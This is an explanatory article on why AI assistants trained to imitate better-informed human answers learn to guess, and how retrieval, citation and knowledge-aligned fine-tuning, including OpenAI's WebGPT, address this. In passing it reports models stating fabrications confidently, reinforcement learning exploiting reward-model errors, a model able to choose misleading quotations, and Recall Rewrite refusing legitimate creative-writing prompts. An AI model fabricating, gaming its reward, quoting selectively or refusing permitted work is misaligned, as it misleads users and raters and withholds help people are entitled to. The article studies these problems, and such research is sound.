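# Retrieval and citations as a remedy for AI assistants that answer beyond what they know

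## Why training on human answers teaches a model to guess

Retrieval and citation tie an AI assistant's answers to documents. Retrieval gives the assistant relevant text before it answers, and citation makes it show which passage supports each statement. Developers turned to both partly because assistants state false things as fluently as true ones, a failure that researchers call hallucination. One of several causes is that developers usually train assistants to imitate the answers of people who know facts the assistants haven't learned.

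An assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its training begins with pretraining, in which it practises this prediction on an enormous amount of text and learns many facts. It stores those facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and papers call this memory parametric knowledge. A pretrained model is not yet much use to talk to. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because real text does both, as Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

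Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called behaviour cloning, comes next. People write example answers, or demonstrations, and developers continue training the model to reproduce them. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes its own answers, people judge which are better, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Developers then use its scores to train the first model further.

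The problem starts with demonstrations, the answers people write for the model to imitate. The person writing one, called the demonstrator, may know the subject well or may have just looked it up, while the model has only its memory. The difference between the information available to each is the knowledge gap, and nothing in the demonstration indicates it.

### Schulman's argument

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, traced part of the hallucination problem to fine-tuning on answers that contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. According to the news site The Decoder, he pictures a pretrained model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph and writes out answers. Suppose a training example gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars. The graph already contains that fact, so the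 model learns to report what it has stored. Now suppose another example gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the film never came up in pretraining. The answer is correct, but the graph has no entry for it, so the model learns to answer even when it has no stored fact to report.

Goldberg argues that when a model is trained on a human answer it doesn't know, it might just memorise that question and its answer, which does little harm or good. But developers want the model to generalise to new questions, and the general habit it learns from such an example is making things up.

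A model also learns to withhold a fact it has stored if a demonstration answers "I don't know." Goldberg raises this problem for models that imitate another model's output, where the student may abstain (decline to answer) because its teacher lacked the fact. The Decoder's summary of the talk attributes withholding to training with incorrect answers, which is a slightly different claim. Either way, the remedy would be to match each demonstration to the model's knowledge, but the people who write demonstrations cannot see what the model knows. Leo Gao had already used probability theory to raise a related worry in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*.

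One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so the model could learn that the film is called Solo. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where fine-tuned models hallucinated less than pretrained ones, and asked for evidence for Goldberg's claim, but there was not much at the time.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a pretrained model, Google's PaLM 2-S, short factual questions, using ten different prompts for each question and collecting the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If the correct answer never appeared, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on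 questions outside the training set.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, before most of the unknown facts had gone in, they did almost no harm. As the model did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell, and the relation was close to a straight line:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. The damage spread to kinds of question that were not in the training set, so learning where an obscure place is could make the model answer wrongly about who founded a company. In the worst case, a model was fine-tuned only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the pretrained model had reliably got right fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% by the end of training.

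So the objection about whole-network training is half right: the model can learn that the film is called Solo, but at a price. What these figures leave open is how the model behaves on a question it cannot answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, went after that directly. Their hypothesis is that a model lowers its training loss on unfamiliar examples by finding the best blind guess, the one distribution of answers that does least badly across all of them when it ignores the question:

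P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i), summed over the unfamiliar examples i

L is the training loss and s_i the target answer. At test time, an unfamiliar question should bring out the same blind guess.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained on multiple-choice questions, with the target answers to unfamiliar ones always B or C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer. In another experiment, the training answers to unfamiliar trivia questions were replaced with "I don't know", and the model then said "I don't know" to unfamiliar test questions instead of making up answers. When the same number of "I don't know" labels weren't tied to unfamiliar questions, the model's abstentions had nothing to do with what it knew. These results come close to directly confirming Schulman's account. Reward models showed the same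 weakness. When a reward model's unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers, it went on to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, so RLHF can inherit the problem it is supposed to fix.

### Guessing or forgetting

A rival explanation for the loss of accuracy is that learning new facts damages the model's memory of old ones, without teaching it any bad habit. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 set-up on small open models. Accuracy on well-known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned the unknown facts.

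They then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the realistic names, but by only 0 to 4 points after training on the identifiers. If fine-tuning had just taught the model to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have done similar harm. Names of intermediate realism caused intermediate losses. With ten thousand facts, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, rising as the names became more like those of real cities.

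Their explanation treats memory as a store that pairs an internal vector k for each subject with a vector u for each answer. Learning a new fact with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how alike the two subjects look inside the model. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece therefore nudges Milan towards Greece too, while a random identifier resembles nothing and disturbs nothing.

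*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of interference. The study used invented people with four attributes each (birth year, death year, university and major). When every training example of one attribute was new to the model, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, and a small amount of such data did more harm than the same amount mixed with known facts. The model also paid less attention to the person's name in the question and relied more on the words around it. The harm spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy dropped 16.6 points on tasks that looked like the training task but had a different meaning, compared with 6.7 points on tasks that had the same meaning but looked different. Adding some known facts at the very end of training repaired most of the loss, which suggests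 that the old facts had not been permanently erased.

This evidence probably doesn't refute Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so their results are good evidence about forgetting. The Han Solo example concerns whether a model guesses or abstains when asked a question it could never have answered, and the experiments of Kang and colleagues are a better guide to that. Fine-tuning on new facts seems to cause both forgetting and guessing.

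### Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning

If demonstrations that outrun the model's knowledge cause the trouble, cutting them back to what the model knows should help. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried this on the long, mixed answers that people really write for assistants. They call the approach knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, and their main version of it, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

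1. A stronger model splits each demonstration into single claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge.
2. For each remaining claim it writes five questions, and the model due for fine-tuning answers each one twice from memory.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions draw an answer that implies it and no more than two draw an answer that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

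About 79% of the factual claims in 3,468 demonstrations passed for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Becker and colleagues compared the result with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with three other ways of approximating what a model knows. They scored each model by the share of its claims that an automatic checker found support for. The models were tested on descriptions of 500 varied entities (WildHalu) and on 500 short biographies.

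| Demonstrations used | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Model's own answers (FLAME) | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Model's own answers, fact-checked and rewritten (Evidence Rewrite) | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Human answers minus low-confidence claims (UNIT_cut) | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
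| Human answers minus claims not recalled (Recall Rewrite) | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite has the best percentages, partly because it declined half of the biographies. The percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported ones fell by half. The UNIT_cut row is in some ways more informative. Trimming the demonstrations reduced unsupported claims by roughly a third, yet the model refused no more often than the ordinary one and made almost exactly as many supported claims.

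To isolate the cause, the same group built three training sets with identical prompts and the same numbers of answers (1,777) and refusals (302), but varied whether the factual claims in the answers were all known, half known or all unknown to the model. When the trained models wrote biographies, 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of their claims were supported, respectively. Making half the claims unknown did about as much harm as making all of them unknown, unlike the linear relationship found in 2024. Although all three models saw the same number of refusals in training, they refused to write 214, 13 and 4 biographies. A model seems to learn when to refuse only if the answers it imitates stay within what it knows, which fits what Kang and colleagues saw with their untied "I don't know" labels. However, the all-known answers also contained more claims each, so knowledge was not the only difference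 between the training sets.

The evidence is limited because the three-way comparison covers one small model, and both tests involve describing a single person or thing. Recall Rewrite also refused more questions it should have answered. In a test of instruction-following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

### Three remedies

The first remedy is to train only on what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 team did this by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with pretraining knowledge. A milder form leaves the doubtful facts in and penalises the model for being too confident of them. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, tried this with three models and raised average factual scores by between 0.5 and 2.8 points, which is also a modest effect.

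Another remedy is to teach the model to express uncertainty. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But it answered only 58.7% of them, so it got about 36% of all questions right, down from 43%. It presumably knew some of the answers it withheld. Reinforcement learning can adjust the balance between answering and abstaining through the reward. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess on a four-option question then averages −1.75, so guessing is better if abstaining also scores −3, and abstaining is better if it scores 0. Their models behaved accordingly. Vempala argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary post-training encourages guessing because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

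Both remedies make a model more honest about what it remembers, but neither adds to its knowledge. If the model doesn't know the name of the Han Solo film, a user who asks for it gets, at best, a refusal. The remaining remedy, covered in the following sections, is grounding, which means making the model answer from evidence (text placed in its input) instead of from memory alone. With a page about the film in the input, the demonstration "Solo" no longer requires the model to state a fact it lacks. Schulman also pointed to grounding in his talk, citing WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web and quotes what it finds.

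## What changes when the training example includes the evidence

Writing the knowledge gap in symbols shows how much guessing grounding should prevent, and under what conditions.

### Guessing what the demonstrator saw

Let x be the question, a the answer, and h whatever else the demonstrator knew or had looked up (h for hidden, because the model never receives it). The demonstrator gives answer a with probability P(a | x, h). The model has only x, so the best it can do in training is to match the average over everything the demonstrators might have known:

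P(a | x) = Σ_h P(a | x, h) · P(h | x)

Leo Gao described the consequence in his 2021 essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Sampling an answer from the left-hand side gives the same results as picking an h at random, according to how likely it is given the question, and then answering exactly as a person who had seen that h would. The model need not carry out these steps internally, but its answers come out as if it had guessed the missing fact and then written with the confidence of someone who had looked it up.

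The sum applies to tone as well as content. If *a* is "I'm not sure" and demonstrators who have looked up the answer never write those words, every term is zero, so the model never writes them either. Gao gives the example of asking for help. A person with good common sense rarely needs to ask about everyday matters, and a model with less common sense copies that person's low rate of asking.

Take an invented example. Users ask when various small bridges opened, and the demonstrators look up every date. For each bridge the model's memory narrows the answer to three possible dates, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and these odds are accurate. The imitator picks each date as often as that date is likely to be true, so its chance of being right is

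0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34

The model is right 34% of the time and always sounds sure. Developers can set it to give its most likely answer every time, which would raise its accuracy to 40%, but it would sound just as sure. An honest reply would list the three dates with their probabilities or admit ignorance, but no demonstrator ever wrote a reply like that.

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents call this the imitation gap. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates it with an agent in the middle of a corridor and a goal at one end. The expert can see the goal and walks straight to it. The student can see only a short distance, so it should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the expert goes left in some examples and right in others, so a student that imitates it learns to step left or right at random until it sees an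 end.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) proved this for self-distillation in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has hidden material, such as a worked solution. The best student matches the teacher's average over the hidden material. The remaining loss equals the mutual information I(A; H | x), which measures how much the hidden material would reveal about the answer when the question is already known. For the bridges, this loss is about 1.57 bits per answer, however many examples the developers add.

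That quantity is zero when the hidden material makes no difference to the answer, and experiments by Hossain and colleagues support this. They cut off a small model's attempts at maths problems partway and let it continue with or without the reference solution. The solution raised the success rate only from 95% to 99% when the original attempt had ended in a correct answer, but from 37% to 77% when it had ended in a wrong one.

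In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on tone by counting words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to maths problems. The model used 182.5 of these words per answer when it worked alone and 8.8 when its input included the full solution. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers it had written alone, and another on 800 it had written with the solution. On the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the model's score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after the first kind of training and to 20.2% after the second.

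Every training answer was correct, so false content cannot explain the drop. The model had learned to write like someone who already has the solution. However, the guided answers were also about a sixth as long, so some of the damage may come from practising less reasoning, regardless of tone. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, attributes such harm to the kind of information hidden from the student, not to self-distillation itself. In its account, a teacher that has the answer stops hesitating, and the student learns to skip the hesitation it still needs.

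### Taking its own guess as evidence

A guess would do less damage if the model went on treating it as a guess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with two boxes to explain why it may not. One box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew beforehand. Every opened box in the records contains the prize. As long as the model only watches the expert, it is right to expect a prize in whichever box the expert opens, though it can't predict which one that will be.

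Then the model plays. It picks a box at random, as the sum implies, and its own choice now sits in its input where the expert's used to be. From this it infers that the prize is in the box it picked:

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = 1

The correct figure is 1/2, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when a model treats its own choice as evidence. The remedy is to treat the model's outputs as interventions, written do(a) in causal notation, and to learn only from what happens afterwards. Then P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) stays at 1/2. Ordinary next-word prediction instead uses the words a model has just written in the same way as words from an informed human author.

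The error compounds in a longer game. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines and an expert who usually plays the best one. They ran the imitator three times for twenty rounds, and in two of the runs it settled on a wrong machine because its early random choices looked like an expert's preference. When they treated past choices as interventions, the imitator moved to the best machine in all three runs. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes how agents that learn from fixed recordings of a better-informed expert can likewise end up just repeating their previous actions.

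*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking a chat assistant about a research paper. The model doesn't know who wrote the paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its input now contains a sentence naming Maxwell as the author. People who wrote such sentences in the training data usually knew who the author was, so the model bases the rest of its answer on its guess.

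Language models do behave this way, although the cause is harder to establish. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It wrongly answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but it could recognise that claim as false when asked about it separately. Across three kinds of question, GPT-4 recognised 87% of the false claims it had made in defence of wrong answers, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. Both models nearly always began with yes or no, before they could have worked out the answer. They were missing a calculation rather than a fact, but Gao had already argued that a difference in ability can cause the same problem as a difference in information.

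In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect even when models had all the facts they needed. They gave models a table of words and numbers and asked for a running total. The more mistakes they planted in the models' earlier answers, the more new mistakes the models made. Larger models were no better, but models that reason at length before answering were unaffected. Self-delusion about hidden facts is therefore probably one of several reasons why models build on their own errors.

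Training a model on the results of its own actions can remove most of the delusion. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had random settings that only the experts knew. The model learned to expect success however it set those five. After further training on its own games, with failures marked, a measure of this false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still couldn't know the five random settings.

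### Putting the evidence in the input

If the training example includes h, the model learns P(a | x, h) directly and doesn't have to sum over possible values of h. This should also prevent self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues show that once the player can see where the prize is, treating a choice as an observation or as an intervention gives the same prediction, because the choice provides no further information about the prize's location. They add that the delusion should be small whenever the input contains enough information about the hidden facts.

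Return to the invented bridges, and suppose that the model answers correctly 97% of the time when a passage giving the date is in its input. An assistant in use has to find that passage first. If search finds it for 80% of questions, and the model still answers the rest by guessing, the overall figure is

0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.34 = 0.844

| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
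| Memory only | 34.0% | 66.0% | 0% |
| Passage always present | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Passage found for 80%; model guesses the rest | 84.4% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Passage found for 80%; model declines the rest | 77.6% | 2.4% | 20.0% |

Search more than doubles the share of right answers. But failed searches account for 13.2 of the remaining 15.6 points of error, and those wrong answers sound just like the right ones. If the assistant declined to answer whenever search failed, it would avoid those errors but also lose the 6.8 points of right answers that come from lucky guesses.

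*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (Wang and Ge, 2026) examines hotel managers' replies to online reviews. In one example, a guest complains about a motel, and the manager explains that it was fully booked at the time and the cheaper rooms had gone. The review contains neither fact, so a model that learns to produce such replies from reviews alone learns to invent details about guests and hotels. Wang and Ge had GPT-4 extract the missing facts from each manager's reply and added them to the training input. They report that fabrication fell substantially.

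Their method takes the facts in each training input from the reply itself, so the input always contains what the answer needs. In use, however, someone has to supply the facts or a search has to find them.

Adding just any relevant document isn't enough either. Call the text in the input e, for evidence. What the model then learns is

P(a | x, e) = Σ_h P(a | x, e, h) · P(h | x, e)

The model stops guessing only if e contains everything in h that affected the answer. At the other extreme, if e is unrelated to what the demonstrator wrote, P(a | x, e) equals P(a | x), and training teaches the model to ignore the evidence.

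In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) trained a system on questions and answers from Reddit, with relevant Wikipedia passages added to the input. It topped the public leaderboard. They then tested the trained system with random passages in place of the relevant ones. Human judges preferred the answers based on relevant passages 40% of the time and those based on random passages 33% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Under a second sampling setting, they slightly preferred the answers based on random passages. Krishna and colleagues suspect two causes. The human answers overlapped little with the retrieved passages, and at least 81% of the test questions had a close paraphrase in the training data, so the model could often answer without using the passages.

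### What the evidence leaves out

Even when demonstrators do work from documents, e rarely contains everything in h. Four gaps remain.

Demonstrators read more than they record. Someone who reads six pages and saves one quotation may have used the other five to rule out a conflicting date or to check that the quoted site is reliable. WebGPT writes its final answers from the recorded quotations alone, so the other five pages would not be available to it.

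Writers who are given a text to work from also bring background knowledge. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in three collections of conversations whose writers had a short text to talk about. In each collection, more than 60% of the sampled human replies included something the text did not support. Much of it was opinion and personal experience, and some was additional factual claims, true or false. Dziri and colleagues call all of it hallucination, since a model with only the text could not have known it. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the best-known collection, 62% of the human replies went beyond the text. After fine-tuning on that collection, GPT-2 went beyond the text in 81% of its replies. A model designed to stay close to the text went beyond it in 36% of its replies, but another 42% fitted the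 conversation badly, mostly because the model copied chunks of the text.

A demonstrator's background knowledge also affects how they search. Someone who half remembers a film's title can type it straight into the search box, but a model without that memory needs a broader first search, which the demonstration doesn't show. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* that an expert who already knows the state of the world will not demonstrate how to gather the information the learner needs.

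Skill is even harder to include in the input. When two pages give different opening dates for a bridge, an experienced reader may notice that one repeats an old error. A model given both pages can still lack the judgement to notice this. It can also lack the skill to reach an answer that takes several steps to infer from the evidence. Gao's example is mental arithmetic. A person who is good at it rarely uses a calculator, and a model with the same information copies that habit even though it is worse at arithmetic.

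Finally, search can fail when the assistant is in use. If every demonstration contains a successful search, the model has no example of what to do without one and may guess. Developers can do more about this gap than about gaps in memory, because the people who write demonstrations can't see what a model has memorized but can see whether the answer is in its input. When it isn't, they can write "I couldn't find this". Annotators for *FaithDial* (2022) did this with Wizard of Wikipedia, rewriting the unsupported replies to match the text and admitting ignorance where necessary.

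### Gao's objection and the reverse gap

Gao thought that giving the model everything the human knows as context would fix the problem in theory but be very impractical, because so much of what people know goes unstated. How impractical it is depends on the question. One passage can supply nearly everything that matters for the date a bridge opened, but grounding should help less with advice that rests on years of experience.

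The second part of the objection is more troubling. If developers leave something out, the model fills the gap with a guess and gives no sign that anything is missing. Requiring a citation for each statement partly helps, since a guessed date should have no passage to cite. A reader who checks will then notice, unless the model cites a passage that merely looks relevant. Gao put more hope in combining imitation with reinforcement learning, because an overconfident model earns less reward. The padlock experiment also suggests that this helps, but a badly designed reward causes its own problems, as Gao also warned.

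The model can also have more information than the demonstrator. Imitation then teaches it to gather information it doesn't need and ignore information it already has, so its decisions are no better than the demonstrator's. An assistant might learn to search for facts it has already learned, or to repeat a demonstrator's mistake that it would otherwise have avoided. Gao thought this less dangerous than overconfidence, though it wastes effort and can make a model look less able than it is. The same model can have more information than the demonstrator on some subjects and less on others.

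The balance between the two probably shifts as models improve. When Hossain and colleagues moved from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a 4-billion-parameter one, the benefit of the reference solution on failed attempts shrank from 40 percentage points to 17, because the larger model could recover more often by itself. But that result concerns mathematics, which a model can work out by reasoning, unlike a fact such as whether a particular motel was full on a particular night.

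## WebGPT: recording how people search and quote

OpenAI's WebGPT was an early attempt to include demonstrators' research in training examples. Demonstrators answered questions using a special web browser that recorded their searches, clicks and quotations along with their final answers. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues describe fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on these recordings. This trained the model to look things up as well as to answer.

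### The text browser

GPT-3 can process and generate only text, so the team built a browser that turns web pages into plain text and accepts typed commands. The team used Microsoft's Bing for searches instead of building its own retrieval system, because Bing already worked well and covered recent pages, and because people can easily demonstrate how to use a search engine.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
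| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the current page as a reference |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and begins the answer |
| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops without answering |

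At each step the model receives a new summary of the browser's state. It contains the question, the quotes saved so far, a list of past actions, the title of the current page, the part of its text now in view and the number of actions left. The model replies with one command, which the browser carries out before the next step. Only what is in the summary carries over, so if the model came across a useful paragraph five steps ago and didn't quote it, it has to find that paragraph again.

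One example in the paper is a question about how to train the local crows to bring gifts. The summary shows a search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", a visit to a birdwatching site, one saved quote and a return to the search results, with 96 actions left. According to the quote, crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans.

To save a quote, the model types the passage, or just its opening and closing words, and the browser looks for that text on the current page. If the text is there, the browser stores it with the page's title and domain. Otherwise it stores nothing, so the model can't invent a quotation, although it can choose a misleading one.

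Browsing stops when the model gives an end command, uses up its actions (100 in the main tests) or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotes. If it has saved at least one quote, it moves on to the final stage, where its input is just the question and the numbered quotes. The model writes its answer from this evidence (e in the previous section) and whatever it remembers from pretraining.

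The browser also hid links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or a reference answer. This made it harder for the model to copy an existing answer.

### What the demonstrator saw and the model did not

Demonstrators used a graphical version of the same browser, which generally gave them the same information and actions the model had. Nakano and colleagues list two exceptions. The model could scroll several steps at once, while people scrolled one step at a time. The model's summary also included its past actions, which people didn't need because they could remember their own.

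Part of the knowledge gap remained because demonstrators could draw on background knowledge and on reading they hadn't quoted, while the training example paired their answer with only the question and the quotes.

Telling demonstrators to write only what their quotes supported could have narrowed this gap. The contractors received a video and a detailed instruction document, which the paper's appendix links to but doesn't reproduce. The paper says answers had to be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references, but it mentions no rule against using unquoted material.

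The saved quotes often left out information needed to answer the question. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked whether the quotes saved for 20 of the test questions contained enough information to answer them. The demonstrators' quotes were sufficient for 10 questions and WebGPT's for 17. For a question about why the benches empty when a fight breaks out in baseball, the demonstrator quoted the opening definition from Wikipedia's article on such brawls. WebGPT quoted the definition and a later passage explaining that the batting team has far fewer people on the field, so players leave the bench to even the numbers.

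Chen and colleagues also used an automatic checker to test whether the quotes supported the answers. It found support for 76% of the sentences in the demonstrators' answers and 91% of those in WebGPT's. The checker matches human judgements only about 83% of the time, so these figures are approximate.

WebGPT went beyond its quotes much less often than the demonstrators, who did so in roughly a quarter of their sentences. A model that only imitated their demonstrations should have done so about as often as they did. Human feedback probably explains part of the difference, because raters gave top priority to avoiding unsupported statements. WebGPT also saved more text, an average of 388 words per question compared with the demonstrators' 309, so it had more to draw on. Chen and colleagues didn't test a model trained on demonstrations alone, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

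### From demonstrations to a reward model

Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a collection from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Krishna and colleagues had used the same collection in their experiment with random passages. For WebGPT, 56 contractors, most with a university degree, produced 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons of two answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, or roughly 5,000 hours of work in total. Five contractors supplied about half the data.

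The team then used four training and selection methods:

1. **Behaviour cloning.** They fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce the demonstrators' commands and answers. Without this step it could not use the browser at all, because it had never seen the commands.
2. **Reward modelling.** Contractors compared two model-written answers to the same question, each with its own references. Starting from the cloned model, the team trained a reward model to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

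   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With a lead of one point, A should win about 73% of the time.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The cloned model browsed and answered new questions, and further training raised its scores from the reward model. A penalty limited how far its behaviour drifted from the cloned model's.
4. **Best-of-n.** The model attempted the same question 4, 16 or 64 times, and the reward model picked the answer with the highest score. This needs no further training, but each answer takes more compute.

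More demonstrations would have improved the cloned model only slowly. Doubling their number raised its score by about 0.13 points, which by the formula means a 53% win rate against the model trained on half as many.

### Why raters needed references

Schulman, one of the project's four leaders, said on the podcast TalkRL in 2022 that the raters didn't necessarily know anything about the topics they were judging. Someone with no background in seismology can't easily tell whether a detailed answer about earthquakes is true. References therefore also gave raters something to check the answers against.

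Raters read each answer with its references, judged how trustworthy the references were and marked how well each claim was supported. Nakano and colleagues didn't require raters to do independent research, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. In the guidelines for the overall verdict, unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question. Extra helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material mattered less.

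Two raters agreed about 73% of the time. Training used only their overall verdicts, because adding the more detailed ratings didn't significantly improve the reward model. Schulman called this frustrating, since a rater might spend half an hour on a comparison that yielded a single bit of information.

Later research supports the idea that evidence helps raters, with some limits. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But people did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people judged those sentences using the fact-checker's search results and selected passages, and the fact-checker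 judged the rest.

Raters relied on the fact-checker too much when they could also see its explanations, verdicts and confidence. As they gained practice, even evidence shown alone stopped helping. Jain and colleagues used a separate system to find the evidence, whereas WebGPT's raters saw only references chosen by the model they were judging. Letting the model choose the references can reward selective quoting, as WebGPT's developers warned.

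Jacob Hilton, another of the project's leaders, saw making answers easier to judge as a large part of its purpose. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022) presents WebGPT as an early step towards models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, made by a system that could feasibly have known this. Hilton saw work on these falsehoods as practice for making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities, do what people want. Hilton thought that training a system to win human approval was unlikely to be enough for either goal, and that WebGPT already showed signs of this approach failing.

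Hilton made a similar case in an interview with the science writer Chris Patrick, published in *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*. He argued that if people can't tell whether an answer is true, they can't give the model useful feedback, and it will keep making the same mistakes. He thought most of WebGPT's benefit was practice for aligning later systems. According to the article, he spent the first half of 2022 on a chat version, then handed it to Schulman, and it eventually became ChatGPT.

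### Results on ELI5

The main version of WebGPT used the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, and combined behaviour cloning with best-of-64. The table gives the results of the human comparisons, with ties counted as half a win for each side.

| Answers compared | Raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
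| Best-of-64 against plain behaviour cloning | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning against plain behaviour cloning | 58% |

Reinforcement learning helped less than best-of-64, and combining the two added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-64 did better because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts, and the reward model could score the finished answers using what each attempt had found. They also suggest that reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit the reward model's errors.

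Reddit answers seldom cite sources, so for the comparison with them the team removed WebGPT's citations and hired new raters, who received short instructions and could check facts with a search engine. The best system built by Krishna and colleagues had won only 23% of comparisons against Reddit answers, although it used far less computing power than even the smallest WebGPT.

The developers consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful. WebGPT and the demonstrators both cited their sources and wrote in a similar style, while many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers. WebGPT was weaker on unfamiliar kinds of question. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it beat GPT-3 but not people.

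### What the 56% says about the knowledge gap

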